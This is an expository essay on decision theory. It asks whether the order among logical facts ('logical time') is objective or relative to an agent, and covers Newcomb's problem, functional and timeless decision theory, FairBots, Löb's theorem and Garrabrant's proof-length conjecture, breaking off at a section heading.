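# Logical time and logical counterfactuals: is the order among logical facts objective or relative to an agent?

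## Why a decision procedure needs an order among logical facts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions, given what it believes and wants. On most theories, the agent considers what would happen if it took each action, then takes the one with the best outcome. Theorists developed the ideas of logical time and logical counterfactuals for the awkward case where the agent is a computer program, or something that works like one, so that mathematics alone settles what it will do.

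What a given program outputs on a given input is an example of a logical fact. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if some logical fact were different. Logical time is an informal ordering of logical facts in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Researchers disagree about where such an ordering comes from, and some doubt that there is one. This matters to anyone building a decision procedure, because the same program in the same situation can choose differently under different orderings.

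### Newcomb's problem with a program in it

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the choice, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. Nobody can now change the contents.

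Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, treats two arguments as central to the problem. The first is that if the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and the million is probably there. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and one-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05%. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, therefore favours one box. The second is that the contents are already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, therefore favours taking both.

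Neal defends taking both boxes in cases that could really occur, where the predictor uses statistical patterns in how people choose. The people choosing have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that the decision really came before the prediction, since deliberation only reveals a view the person already held. Neal rejects this because people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion.

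That reply seems strong for people but much weaker for programs. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor has its source code. The program can still reconsider, in that it may run for a long time and reverse a provisional verdict, but the reversal is a step of the computation that the predictor could have worked out in advance. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts. In that case he recommends taking one box even on causal grounds, because the person cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. This argument depends on that uncertainty, so it does not help a program that knows exactly what and where it is and still has to compare its options.

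### A supposition that mathematics rules out

Call the program A, and suppose it takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic procedure has exactly one action it will select, which leaves it unclear what "would happen" if it selected another. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to arithmetic. A gives the same output on the same input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world. So when A considers "if I took both boxes", it supposes a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers have built theories of conditionals with impossible antecedents, but classical logic offers no way to tell good conditionals of this kind from bad ones.

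Let A() = 1 mean "A takes one box" and A() = 2 mean "A takes both". A() = 1 is provable, so assuming A() = 2 gives 1 = 2. Any sentence Q then follows, because 1 = 2 implies "1 = 2 or Q", and 1 does not equal 2. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It makes the conditional "if A() = 2, the agent gets $1,001,000" a theorem, along with "if A() = 2, the agent gets nothing".

A procedure that chooses by such theorems can go badly wrong, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a program that always outputs "Low". The outputs High, Med and Low would earn 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A search for a proof that some output earns 3 may try Med before High. It will then find a proof that Med earns 3, because the program provably never outputs Med and anything follows from supposing that it does. The search therefore names Med as the best choice.

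Using probabilities does not solve this problem. An agent that is certain it will not take an action gives that action probability zero, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that the expected result conditional on taking it is then 0/0. The agent could keep a little doubt, for example by allowing that a cosmic ray might strike its circuits and cause the action. The ratio is then defined, but it gives the result to expect if the hardware has failed, while the agent needs to know what to expect from an ordinary choice.

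Asking instead "what if I used a different decision procedure?" does not help, as Yudkowsky and Soares found when they tried it. The predictor bases its forecast on the procedure that the agent actually runs. To keep the forecast consistent with its action, the agent has to imagine that its actual procedure gives the other procedure's output, which is the same impossible supposition.

Yet people often reason from impossible suppositions, apparently with some success. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the example of P = NP. Whether P equals NP is an open question, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That conditional seems right, and would still seem right after a proof that P does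 not equal NP. But by explosion, "if P equalled NP, encryption would be stronger than ever" would then be just as provable, so whatever makes the first conditional better must come from something other than deduction.

### From dependence to order

Causal models show what a designer is missing. Such a model has one equation for each variable. To suppose that somebody sets a variable from outside, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, one deletes that variable's equation and puts the chosen value into all the others. Take an imaginary lesion G that disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and let A be smoking and Y cancer. If an outside intervention sets smoking to the value a, cancer becomes

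Y(a) = f(G, a, ε),

where ε stands for everything else about the person that bears on cancer. The lesion G keeps its old value, because G is not downstream of A. The direction of the arrows settles what to recompute and what to leave alone.

The designer has no such diagram for logical facts. In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is over whether the forecast depends on A's output. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if the forecast stays fixed while the output varies, but taking one box is better by $999,000 if the forecast varies with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that depend on its procedure's output, and they call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between a function and any physical systems that compute it. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the world must agree when given the same sum, though neither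 acts on the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and imagining one of them green leaves the other pink. Logical influence is the broader term for links in which one computation's output is held to determine or affect another's without physically causing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how the agent is to detect these links, and they concede that the lack of a satisfactory account is the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein likewise ask for a better notion of how "changing" one logical fact can "affect" another. Another approach is to stipulate the links, as classical game theory does by assuming that the other players' policies stay the same when one player deviates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces that default with an explicit list of the relations that may hold between agents.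 These relations might come from nature (kinship, for instance) or from a designer who makes a system play against itself. This approach works where somebody knows the relations beforehand, but it gives no method for finding them in a problem where nobody has specified them.

Sorting facts into "varies" and "fixed" comes close to ordering them once the designer wants the sorting to work for more than one supposition. Say that g comes after f if g may vary when the agent supposes f to be otherwise. If g comes after f, and h comes after g, then a change in f can reach h through g, so h also comes after f. If f and g each come after the other, the agent sets f by hand and recomputes g, which then requires a new value of f. The agent must either overwrite its own supposition or ignore a dependence it has just accepted. If no two facts each come after the other, the relation is a partial order,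 in which two facts may also be unordered, as the millionth digit of π and A's choice of boxes presumably are. Real decision problems may not always allow such an order, since two programs may each read the other's code.

Clock time does not supply the order. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), by Wolpert and Benford, treats the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers as one about which dependence structure the story describes. Once the structure is specified, the question has a unique answer, and the analysis uses no time variable. Neal objects that one of their two structures makes the forecast statistically independent of the choice, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. He adds that a forecast can be correlated with a choice without being an effect of it. The objection is fair, but it concerns which structure to choose, and both sides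 still use a dependence structure to decide the case. Similarly, as *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes, game theorists call two moves simultaneous when neither player knows the other's move when choosing, even if they move at different times.

### Logical time

The name for the missing order, logical time, comes from the online forum LessWrong, where Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2018) set out the idea in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. His opening example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game forward in her head, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but it still exists as a matter of logic, and the real game depends on its outcome. The player is therefore logically later than the game she imagined.

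His other example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. (These figures are from Yudkowsky and Soares.) Once in the city, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. An agent that can foresee its own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert.

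Demski casts Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, as the driver. Ekman judges from experience of other people, and his judgement is reliable because the hitchhiker's computation resembles theirs. In Demski's picture, they are alike because of a logical fact, much earlier in logical time, that governs the connection between faces and behaviour. Ekman reads the hitchhiker's face before the payment in clock time, but in logical time both events come after the fact that links them.

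A commenter on the post, dranorter, who was evidently among the first to discuss the term, recalls a slightly different story as the original motivation. Ekman has already caught the hitchhiker lying, and the hitchhiker wants a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless, since the same person lied a moment ago. The hitchhiker has to show that they are now in the logical future of the version who lied and died, and that they have learned from it. They must also show that further thought during the drive will not lead them to a different conclusion.

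Demski traces the term to a conference call and does not remember who used it first. He also credits an earlier post by Scott Garrabrant on probability and things that are "space-like" separated from the reasoner. In physics, two events are space-like separated when neither can influence the other. In logic, the word describes facts that come neither before nor after the agent's own decision, which a partial order allows.

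Demski strongly warns that logical time is an informal aid to intuition. He isn't interested in defining it except through logical causality, and he says it "adds nothing, formally" to an account of which logical facts depend on which. A designer should take this literally, because saying that the forecast comes later than the choice only restates that it depends on the choice, and the designer still has to justify that dependence. The word "time" also suggests assumptions that still need justification, such as that the order has no loops and is the same for everyone. Demski leaves open whether loops can occur. His title makes the bolder claim that an agent may treat a single encounter as one round of a repeated game.

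### Proof order and learning order

Demski's post uses "earlier" in two senses, which can give different orders. When he wants a definite model, he imagines a theorem prover that proves every theorem in some sequence, for example by length of proof, and identifies logical time with time of proof. In a comment below the post, he writes that logical truth is timeless "but any logical system must have a proof ordering". This is proof order, which ranks sentences by how they can be proved in a fixed formal system, regardless of who is reasoning. When he describes agents, he says that they make themselves later by looking at smaller examples, including the same game played by agents who have had less time to think. This is learning order, the order in which a particular agent comes to prove or believe sentences.

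A variant of Newcomb's problem separates the two. Both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that A, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the variant from Gary Drescher, hold that it is equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker.) Suppose that the shortest proof of what A does on seeing two full boxes is 1,000 lines long. The predictor runs A's program and then does some further checking, so the shortest proof of its forecast is 2,000 lines long.

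In proof order, A's output comes first and the forecast may vary with it. If A took both boxes, the million would be missing, so A takes one and leaves with $1,000,000. In learning order, the forecast comes first, because A sees the million, and so knows the forecast, before it has worked out its own choice. The forecast then stays fixed, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. But the predictor foresees this choice, so an agent that uses this order never finds the million and leaves with $1,000.

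This result depends on the line counts, so it does not show that proof order is better. Suppose the million is hidden again and the predictor uses a shortcut, still reliable, whose forecast has a proof of only 500 lines. Proof order now puts the forecast first, which favours taking both boxes. Learning order leaves the forecast open, since A has seen nothing yet, and so permits the reasoning that favours taking one.

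The two readings differ on whether the order belongs to mathematics or to an agent's state of knowledge. If it belongs to mathematics, agents who have never met share it, and an agent can be wrong about it. Even then, it is objective only relative to a formal system and a way of measuring proofs, which somebody has to choose. If it belongs to each agent's state of knowledge, every agent has an order without further work, but two agents in the same situation may disagree about which logical facts depend on which others. The commenter dranorter raised this problem early, asking when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time.

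### Arithmetic and two theorems about it

Both readings need a specific proof system, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can prove the output of every program that halts, so whenever A reaches a decision, PA proves which decision it is and refutes the alternatives. The notation □P means "PA proves P".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons only in PA therefore cannot rule out that PA proves a contradiction.

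Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write it as

□(□P → P) → □P.

PA can prove that a sentence is true if provable only when PA also proves the sentence itself. So if a program searches for proofs about its own behaviour, and PA proves that the program would make a claim true if it found a proof of the claim, then such a proof exists. Some of these proofs are spurious, meaning that they validly prove that an action has a bad result but exist only because the program does not take that action.

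## Drawing the dependencies and finding the circles

A designer who wants a program to choose by comparing suppositions has to start with a graph. In an ordinary causal graph, nodes stand for physical variables and arrows run from causes to effects. If the program's choice is a logical fact, the graph also needs nodes for the outputs of computations, and the designer must decide which way the arrows at those nodes point.

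### Nodes for computations

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) gives a reason for these extra nodes that doesn't involve predictors. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has inspected the complete physical state of both, trusts them, and has heard from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. An ordinary causal graph links the displays only through the machines' shared history, such as the factory that made them. Once the observer knows the state of both machines, that history provides no further information about the displays, so the graph treats them as independent. If the observer gives each number a 50% chance, independence implies a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. But no sensible observer would pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 in that case.

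To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The node is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. People learn its value by using a calculator, pencil and paper, or mental arithmetic. He denies that this commits him to saying that numbers move physical objects. He claims that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, so the graph should represent the computation as one.

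Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats the agent's own decision the same way. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a person who runs as copyable software and faces Newcomb's problem. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., show the copy exactly what Andy will see, and fill the opaque box according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The graph has one node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, and another arrow from the copy's choice to the box. To evaluate an option, the agent cuts any arrows into the computation's node, sets the node to that option and recomputes everything downstream. Because the copy's choice changes with the node, the opaque box is full when the node is set to "one box" and empty when it is set to "both boxes". *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the rule as choosing as though you controlled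 the logical output of an abstract computation.

A causal decision theorist who watched Andy play would infer Andy's choice from his copy's. When playing himself, the theorist would treat the two choices as independent and imagine taking one box while his own copy takes both. Yudkowsky objects that this supposes two outputs for one computation, which the theorist can see is impossible. A TDT agent also supposes impossible things, because only one of its options is the actual output, but it does not yet know which ones are impossible. So whether a supposition is acceptable depends on what the agent has already worked out, which lends some support to the view that the order among logical facts is relative to an agent.

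### Which way the arrows point

Arrows from a computation to the machines that run it cause little trouble, but problems arise when a predictor runs a different computation from the agent's.

Yudkowsky treats A and B as a single node if the agent can prove that A implies B and that not-A implies not-B. A predictor who saves effort by skipping parts of Andy's reasoning that provably make no difference therefore shares Andy's node. For a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000, Yudkowsky instead draws an arrow from Andy's computation to a separate node for the forecast, arguing that changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, while changing the predictor's simulation would not change Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", and it has a gap. If somebody edited Andy's program before the predictor read it, the forecast would follow the edit. But the agent is asking what would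 follow if the unedited program had a different output, and facts about editing programs do not obviously answer that.

He also doubts that causal graphs suit mathematics at all. In a causal chain from A through B and C to D, someone who knows A can still learn more about D by observing C, but in a chain of implications, knowing A settles D at once.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, states the requirement more generally. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

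FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, G the graph, x what the agent has observed, and V the value of the outcome. The operator do(...) is the surgery already described. The FDT inside the brackets is a node in the agent's model that stands for the output of the procedure the agent is running. Which node the agent sets depends on what it observes. If it sees two full boxes, for example, it sets the node for its procedure's output on the input "two full boxes". The boxes' contents lie downstream of that node, so the agent recomputes them even though it can see them.

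Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P to a scenario where the sentence is true. They could not define one, so they require somebody to supply G. Subjunctive dependence, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* also relies on, gives some of G's arrows, those from a function to its implementations. Physics gives others, since Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display depends on the calculator, and not the other way round. Neither source gives a direction between two different functions, such as Andy's procedure and a shortcut that reliably predicts its output.

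### An operator that forgets

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to explain both how the surgery works and where the graph comes from. In physical cases, an agent never observes anything downstream of an action it has yet to take, so it makes no difference whether the do-operator only cuts the arrows into the action or also erases what the agent knows about the action's effects. The choice does matter for logical nodes. The hitchhiker standing in the city, for example, has already observed the rescue, which is downstream of "my procedure pays".

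| | Keep observations of downstream nodes | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut arrows into the action node** | Leaves the driver unpaid | Pays the driver |
| **Leave those arrows in place** | Leaves the driver unpaid (this is evidential decision theory) | Pays the driver |

An agent that remembers it is in the city treats the rescue as settled, so it sees paying as only a loss of money. If it forgets where it is, it can consider how its procedure's output affects its chances of rescue. This is why, under the operator, the hitchhiker pays without any earlier commitment.

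It is less clear whether to cut the incoming arrows as well. Suppose an agent has proved early in life that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would not prevent its death. An agent that forgets downstream facts but leaves the incoming arrows in place burns the $10, because burning it is evidence of survival, while an agent that also cuts the arrows keeps its money. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves the choice open, and expresses doubt that an agent could ever prove this without some logical dependence between burning the money and dying.

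This approach requires a dependency graph, because an agent has to know which facts are downstream before it can forget them. The essay proposes starting with an intuitive guess at the graph and testing it against conditional independence, that is, checking which facts stop being informative about which others once the agent knows a third. If the agent already knows too much for the test to work, it has to return to an earlier state of knowledge or use some measure of how much the arguments for two facts overlap. The essay doesn't work out a method for forgetting a logical fact while remembering how it relates to others.

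The independence test can sometimes give a direction. Suppose a predictor is right except when a rare fault reverses her forecast, the agent is 60% confident that it will take one box, and the fault is independent of the agent's choice. The fault is not independent of the forecast, because the chance of a one-box forecast is 60% without the fault and 40% with it. Arrows from both the choice and the fault into the forecast fit this pattern. An arrow from the forecast to the choice does not, because the fault and the choice would then normally be dependent.

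Without the fault, choice and forecast always agree, so whatever is independent of one is independent of the other, and swapping their labels leaves every probability unchanged. The test therefore cannot determine which depends on the other. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that different graphs can match the same probabilities, but replies that real graphs are rich enough for some further fact to distinguish between them. That seems plausible for noisy predictors, but it cannot help with two facts that the agent knows to be equivalent, because any further fact that bears on one bears equally on the other.

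### How circles arise

Equivalence has no direction. If PA proves that A and B have the same truth value, an agent can infer either from the other. Implication has no direction either, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". Yudkowsky makes this point in an exchange with Gary Drescher, published as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. An alarm and an earthquake can each be evidence for the other, but only the earthquake causes the alarm, and classical logic has nothing that corresponds to this difference. A designer who draws an arrow wherever one fact lets the agent infer another will therefore draw many arrows in both directions.

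Merging equivalent facts into one node removes some of these circles, but the designer has to limit the merging. If PA proves both A and B, it also proves that they are equivalent, however unrelated they are. Merging everything that PA can prove equivalent would therefore put all its theorems in one node and all the sentences it refutes in another. Merging is only useful for equivalences that the agent can establish before it knows whether either fact is true.

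Merging nodes works well for two copies of one program. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If each choice has its own node, with arrows both ways, neither choice comes first. Merging them into one node for the shared procedure removes the circle, and each agent then gets $1,000,000 if that node is set to "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is set to "defect".

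*Operationalizing FDT* describes a case where the single node matters even more. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a button. Every press costs $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. A causal agent that expects the other copies to do nothing expects to lose $1 by pressing. An agent that sets the shared node compares three presses, worth $997, with none, worth $0.

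The merger depends on the copies receiving the same input. If one copy is told "you are player one" and the other "you are player two", they compute the same function on different inputs, and the designer needs a further argument that the difference does not matter.

**Two agents predicting each other.** Suppose programs X and Y each forecast the other's choice perfectly and then choose 0 or 1. If each copies its forecast, their choices x and y must satisfy x = y and y = x, which allows both to choose 0 or both to choose 1. If Y instead does the opposite of its forecast, the equations are x = y and y = 1 − x, which have no solution, so at least one program cannot forecast perfectly. If each forecasts by running the other's code, neither finishes, because X runs Y, which runs X, and so on.

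Surgery does give X an answer, because X can cut the arrow into its own output, set that output to 1 and recompute Y. But Y can do the same with its own output. X's graph then has an arrow from x to y and Y's has an arrow from y to x, so each program treats the other's output as dependent on its own. Neither graph contains a circle, but only because each omits the arrow that the other keeps. Cutting at one's own node also doesn't break every circle. If Y and Z forecast each other while X decides whether to bet on the result, X can set its own output but still can't recompute theirs.

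**Two FairBots.** FairBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by looking for a proof about its opponent, whose source code it can read:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof in PA that the opponent
        cooperates with this program
    if such a proof exists, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

(No real program can finish an unlimited search and then report failure, so practical versions stop at a maximum proof length, and the argument below then needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem.) Against a program that always defects, FairBot also defects, since PA could prove that such a program cooperates only if PA were inconsistent.

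Suppose that two FairBots with differently written code meet. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates" and B the sentence "the second cooperates". Each is waiting, in effect, for a proof about the other, and one might expect both searches to fail. Löb's theorem shows that they succeed:

1. PA can read the two programs, so it proves that A holds exactly when □B holds, and that B holds exactly when □A holds.
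2. Let P be the sentence "A and B". PA proves that if P has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof. In symbols, □P → (□A and □B).
3. By step 1, □B gives A and □A gives B. So PA proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P.
5. So PA proves both A and B. Each search finds a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The simpler equations "A if and only if B" and "B if and only if A" would also have allowed mutual defection. Löb's theorem rules it out because each program responds to a proof about the other program, not directly to the other's move. But the argument doesn't put A before B. Its steps stay valid if A and B are swapped, so a rule that used it to draw an arrow from A to B would also have to draw one from B to A. Merging the two sentences doesn't remove the circle either. If the programs have identical code, there is just one sentence P, which holds exactly when □P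 does, and its node has an arrow to itself.

### Drescher's problem

An agent can also draw an arrow where there should be none. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that a computation D depends on the agent's decision C if supposing different outputs for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output, given what it currently knows. Drescher replied with a new version of the transparent-box problem. The predictor runs two computations, D and E. D is true if the agent would take one box on seeing the million. E is true if a certain digit of π is zero, and that digit is so far out that the agent can only give this a 10% chance. The predictor puts in the million if exactly one of D and E is true.

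The agent sees the million, so it knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If it considers taking both boxes, D is false, so it infers that E is true and the digit is zero. If it considers taking one box, D is true, so it infers that E is false and the digit is not zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, a digit of π therefore depends on the agent's choice. The million stays in place in both cases, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.

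This reasoning costs the agent a lot of money. An agent that would take one box on seeing the million finds it 90% of the time, whenever the digit is not zero, while an agent that would take both boxes finds it only 10% of the time. If both kinds of agent take both boxes when the million is missing, the first averages $900,100 and the second $101,000.

One of the two ways Yudkowsky saw to repair the theory was to build a complete graph of mathematics that records which facts make which others true. Drescher asked what the arrows would mean and what would keep the graph free of circles. Yudkowsky admitted that the intuition behind it was not secure. Intuitively, the decision controls whether exactly one of D and E is true while E stays fixed, but D is just as constant as E, and changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

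Yudkowsky preferred to separate mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning from that gained by observation. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because it looked in a box. So the graph should have a physical node for the contents of the box, with arrows into it from both D and E. When the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, D changes and the contents change with it, but E keeps its 10% chance. The million is then 90% likely to be missing, so the agent takes one box. As a general rule, he suggested that if an agent learns some mathematics by observing a descendant of its own decision, or of that decision's logical implications, it should keep this knowledge in the causal graph and not use it in logical inference.

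The rule also handles a case that Yudkowsky had not been trying to solve. A reliable informant tells the agent that it will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma as Agent X, which is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If the informant learned this by checking both moves, the agent and the paper are separate causes of the report, and cooperating would not change what is written on the paper. If the agent had instead compared its own program with another and proved that they agree, without knowing their output, it could treat the other program's move as varying with its own. One commenter objected that the reason for the correlation is irrelevant once the agent knows about it, because only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible. Another pointed out that an agent told its answer will match the Nth digit of π still cannot choose the digit. The second comment seems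 right, and it shows why knowing that two facts agree is not enough to justify drawing an arrow between them.

Drescher still had strong objections to the rule. Suppose the agent learns a theorem from an automated theorem prover. It learned the theorem by observing a screen, but it would be strange to forbid it to reason from the theorem. Or suppose that the predictor simulates the whole universe, proves that the million is in the box, and tells the agent, whose eyes are closed, about the proof. The agent then has a mathematical proof instead of an observation, and the original mistake returns. Drescher also objected that the rule is circular. It applies to whatever descends from the decision, but an account of dependence was supposed to tell the agent what that includes. In the original problem, the agent can work this out from the physical story, since the predictor plainly runs D and E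 before filling the box. The rule helps less when the agent has only mathematics to go on.

### Imposing an order, adding detail, or keeping the circle

A designer can break a circle by putting one of its members first, as proof order and learning order both do. Surgery then works as it does in physics. But the circle may give no reason to prefer either starting point. Suppose two agents in the position of the FairBots choose by surgery, with the twin's payoffs. If the order puts A before B, the first agent expects its defection to bring about the other's, so it cooperates. The second agent treats A as fixed and gains $1,000 by defecting. If the order leaves A and B unrelated, each agent holds the other's move fixed, and both defect. Imposing an order therefore avoids contradiction but may lose cooperation.

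Scott Garrabrant suggests that a coarse, abstract version of an event can come before the event itself, which would break the circle without choosing between the agents. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the agent's action comes first, then the filling of the boxes, then the action in full physical detail. With two FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program's actual run. The apparent loop is then a path through two nodes, which seemed to be one because both describe the same action.

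Garrabrant raises the main objection himself. The detailed action determines the coarse one, since anyone who knows every movement of the agent's arm knows how many boxes it took. Causal graphs normally put an arrow from a variable to anything that is a function of it, so this arrow would run from detailed to coarse, the opposite of what he needs. A designer could leave that arrow out and keep only a path from the coarse node to the detailed one. But someone could then add a second copy of the coarse node, downstream of the detailed one, without adding any new information. The two copies always have the same value, so the proposal has to explain why they can't trade places. One reply is that they play different roles in the model, and another is that a further logical node could serve as their common cause. Neither reply yet gives a rule for telling which copy is the early one. The proposal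 therefore needs a theory of causation that can handle variables at different levels of detail, and Garrabrant thinks the standard theory does not do this well.

One can also keep the circle and solve it as a set of simultaneous equations. Vladimir Slepnev has proposed doing this with modal fixed points, which come from provability logic, where □Q means that Q is provable. If every mention of one program's behaviour in another's definition lies inside a □, the equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. One can find it in stages. At stage 0, every □ claim counts as true. At each later stage, □Q counts as true if Q came out true at all earlier stages. For programs like these, the values eventually stop changing, and if PA proves only truths, the final values are what the programs actually do.

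For two FairBots, both cooperate at every stage. A better test is FairBot against an awkward opponent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that FairBot cooperates:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| Opponent | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

With perfect forecasts, this pair would have no solution, like x = y and y = 1 − x when x and y can only be 0 or 1. With proofs instead of forecasts, there is a solution because a proof search can fail. The opponent does cooperate, but PA cannot prove it, so FairBot defects. The method therefore gets a unique answer by giving up the assumption that each program always forecasts the other correctly.

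A unique solution describes only what the programs do. To find what would happen if one of them did otherwise, one can replace its equation with a constant and solve the rest. If the first FairBot's equation becomes "cooperates", the second also cooperates, and if it becomes "defects", the second defects. These results are sensible, but they describe the second FairBot facing a simpler program that always makes the same move. An opponent whose move depends on how a program is written, as well as on what it does, might respond quite differently to the replacement than to the original.

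Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria keep the circle in a different form. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action a player might take is at least as good as the alternatives, given what that action indicates about the others. The definition doesn't require anyone to specify which action comes first. In the twin's dilemma, suppose both players defect with a tiny probability ε, each of the two mixed outcomes has probability ε², and both players cooperate otherwise. If one player cooperates, the other almost certainly does too, and if one defects, the other defects with probability 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Cooperation is then worth about $1,000,000 and defection about $1,000, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

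Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Suppose both players almost always defect, each mixed outcome has probability ε, and mutual cooperation has probability ε². A player who cooperates then almost certainly meets defection and gets nothing, which is worse than the $1,000 from mutual defection. The two cases differ in what the tiny probabilities imply about an action a player almost never takes. A designer who uses this method does not need to put the players' actions in order, but must specify how those actions would be correlated if a player deviated from the expected action. The equilibrium condition alone does not determine that correlation.

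## Ordering by length of proof

Equivalences and implications don't show a designer which way to draw an arrow of dependence, but differences in the lengths of their proofs might. Scott Garrabrant proposed this at a decision theory workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. His proposal is the main attempt to derive dependence among logical facts from mathematics, without considering who is reasoning.

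### Garrabrant's conjecture

Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

When PA refutes φ, it proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ by explosion. But a proof by explosion has to refute φ first, and if φ is about the output of a long computation, the refutation may be about as long as the computation. A much shorter proof of φ → ψ must derive ψ from φ without refuting φ, which suggests a real connection between them.

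Suppose a Newcomb agent thinks for a million steps and then takes one box, and the predictor runs the same program. Let φ be "the agent takes both boxes" and ψ be "the opaque box is empty". A proof that φ implies ψ might take 50 lines. The predictor runs the agent's program, so its forecast matches the agent's output, and the opaque box is empty if the agent takes both. Unless there is a shortcut, a proof that φ implies the box is full has to go through all million steps. The conjecture therefore implies that the box would be empty if the agent took both, which favours taking one.

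The simplest proof order compares the lengths of the proofs of two facts, while Garrabrant compares those of two conditionals. This change helps with the reliable shortcut predictor, whose forecast came first in proof order because its proof took only 500 lines. Under the conjecture, the forecast can still depend on the choice if proving that the two always match takes far fewer than 500 lines.

Garrabrant offered this only as a sufficient condition, so nothing follows from it when the two proofs have similar lengths. He also deliberately left three of its terms informal.

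He had no definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence", though he thought one would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he relied on examples. One example uses 3SAT, a problem about logical formulas. A fast method for solving 3SAT would imply that P equals NP, so "P equals NP" is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast solution" and "P does not equal NP" is not, whichever is true.

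Garrabrant suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample, because he wanted a single pair of sentences to be enough to refute the conjecture. He could instead have required only that there be some computable function f such that the conjecture holds whenever one proof is longer than f of the other's length. But no single pair could refute that version, because a defender could always choose a faster-growing f.

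Garrabrant did not specify a proof system for "length of the shortest proof". Suppose PA does not prove "φ implies not-ψ", but a stronger system proves it in a few lines, and people reject ψ as a consequence of φ because of that short proof. He did not want to count such a case as a counterexample.

Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture could not be right. After many failed attempts to refute it, they nicknamed it "the Trolljecture".

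### Eisenstat's counterexample

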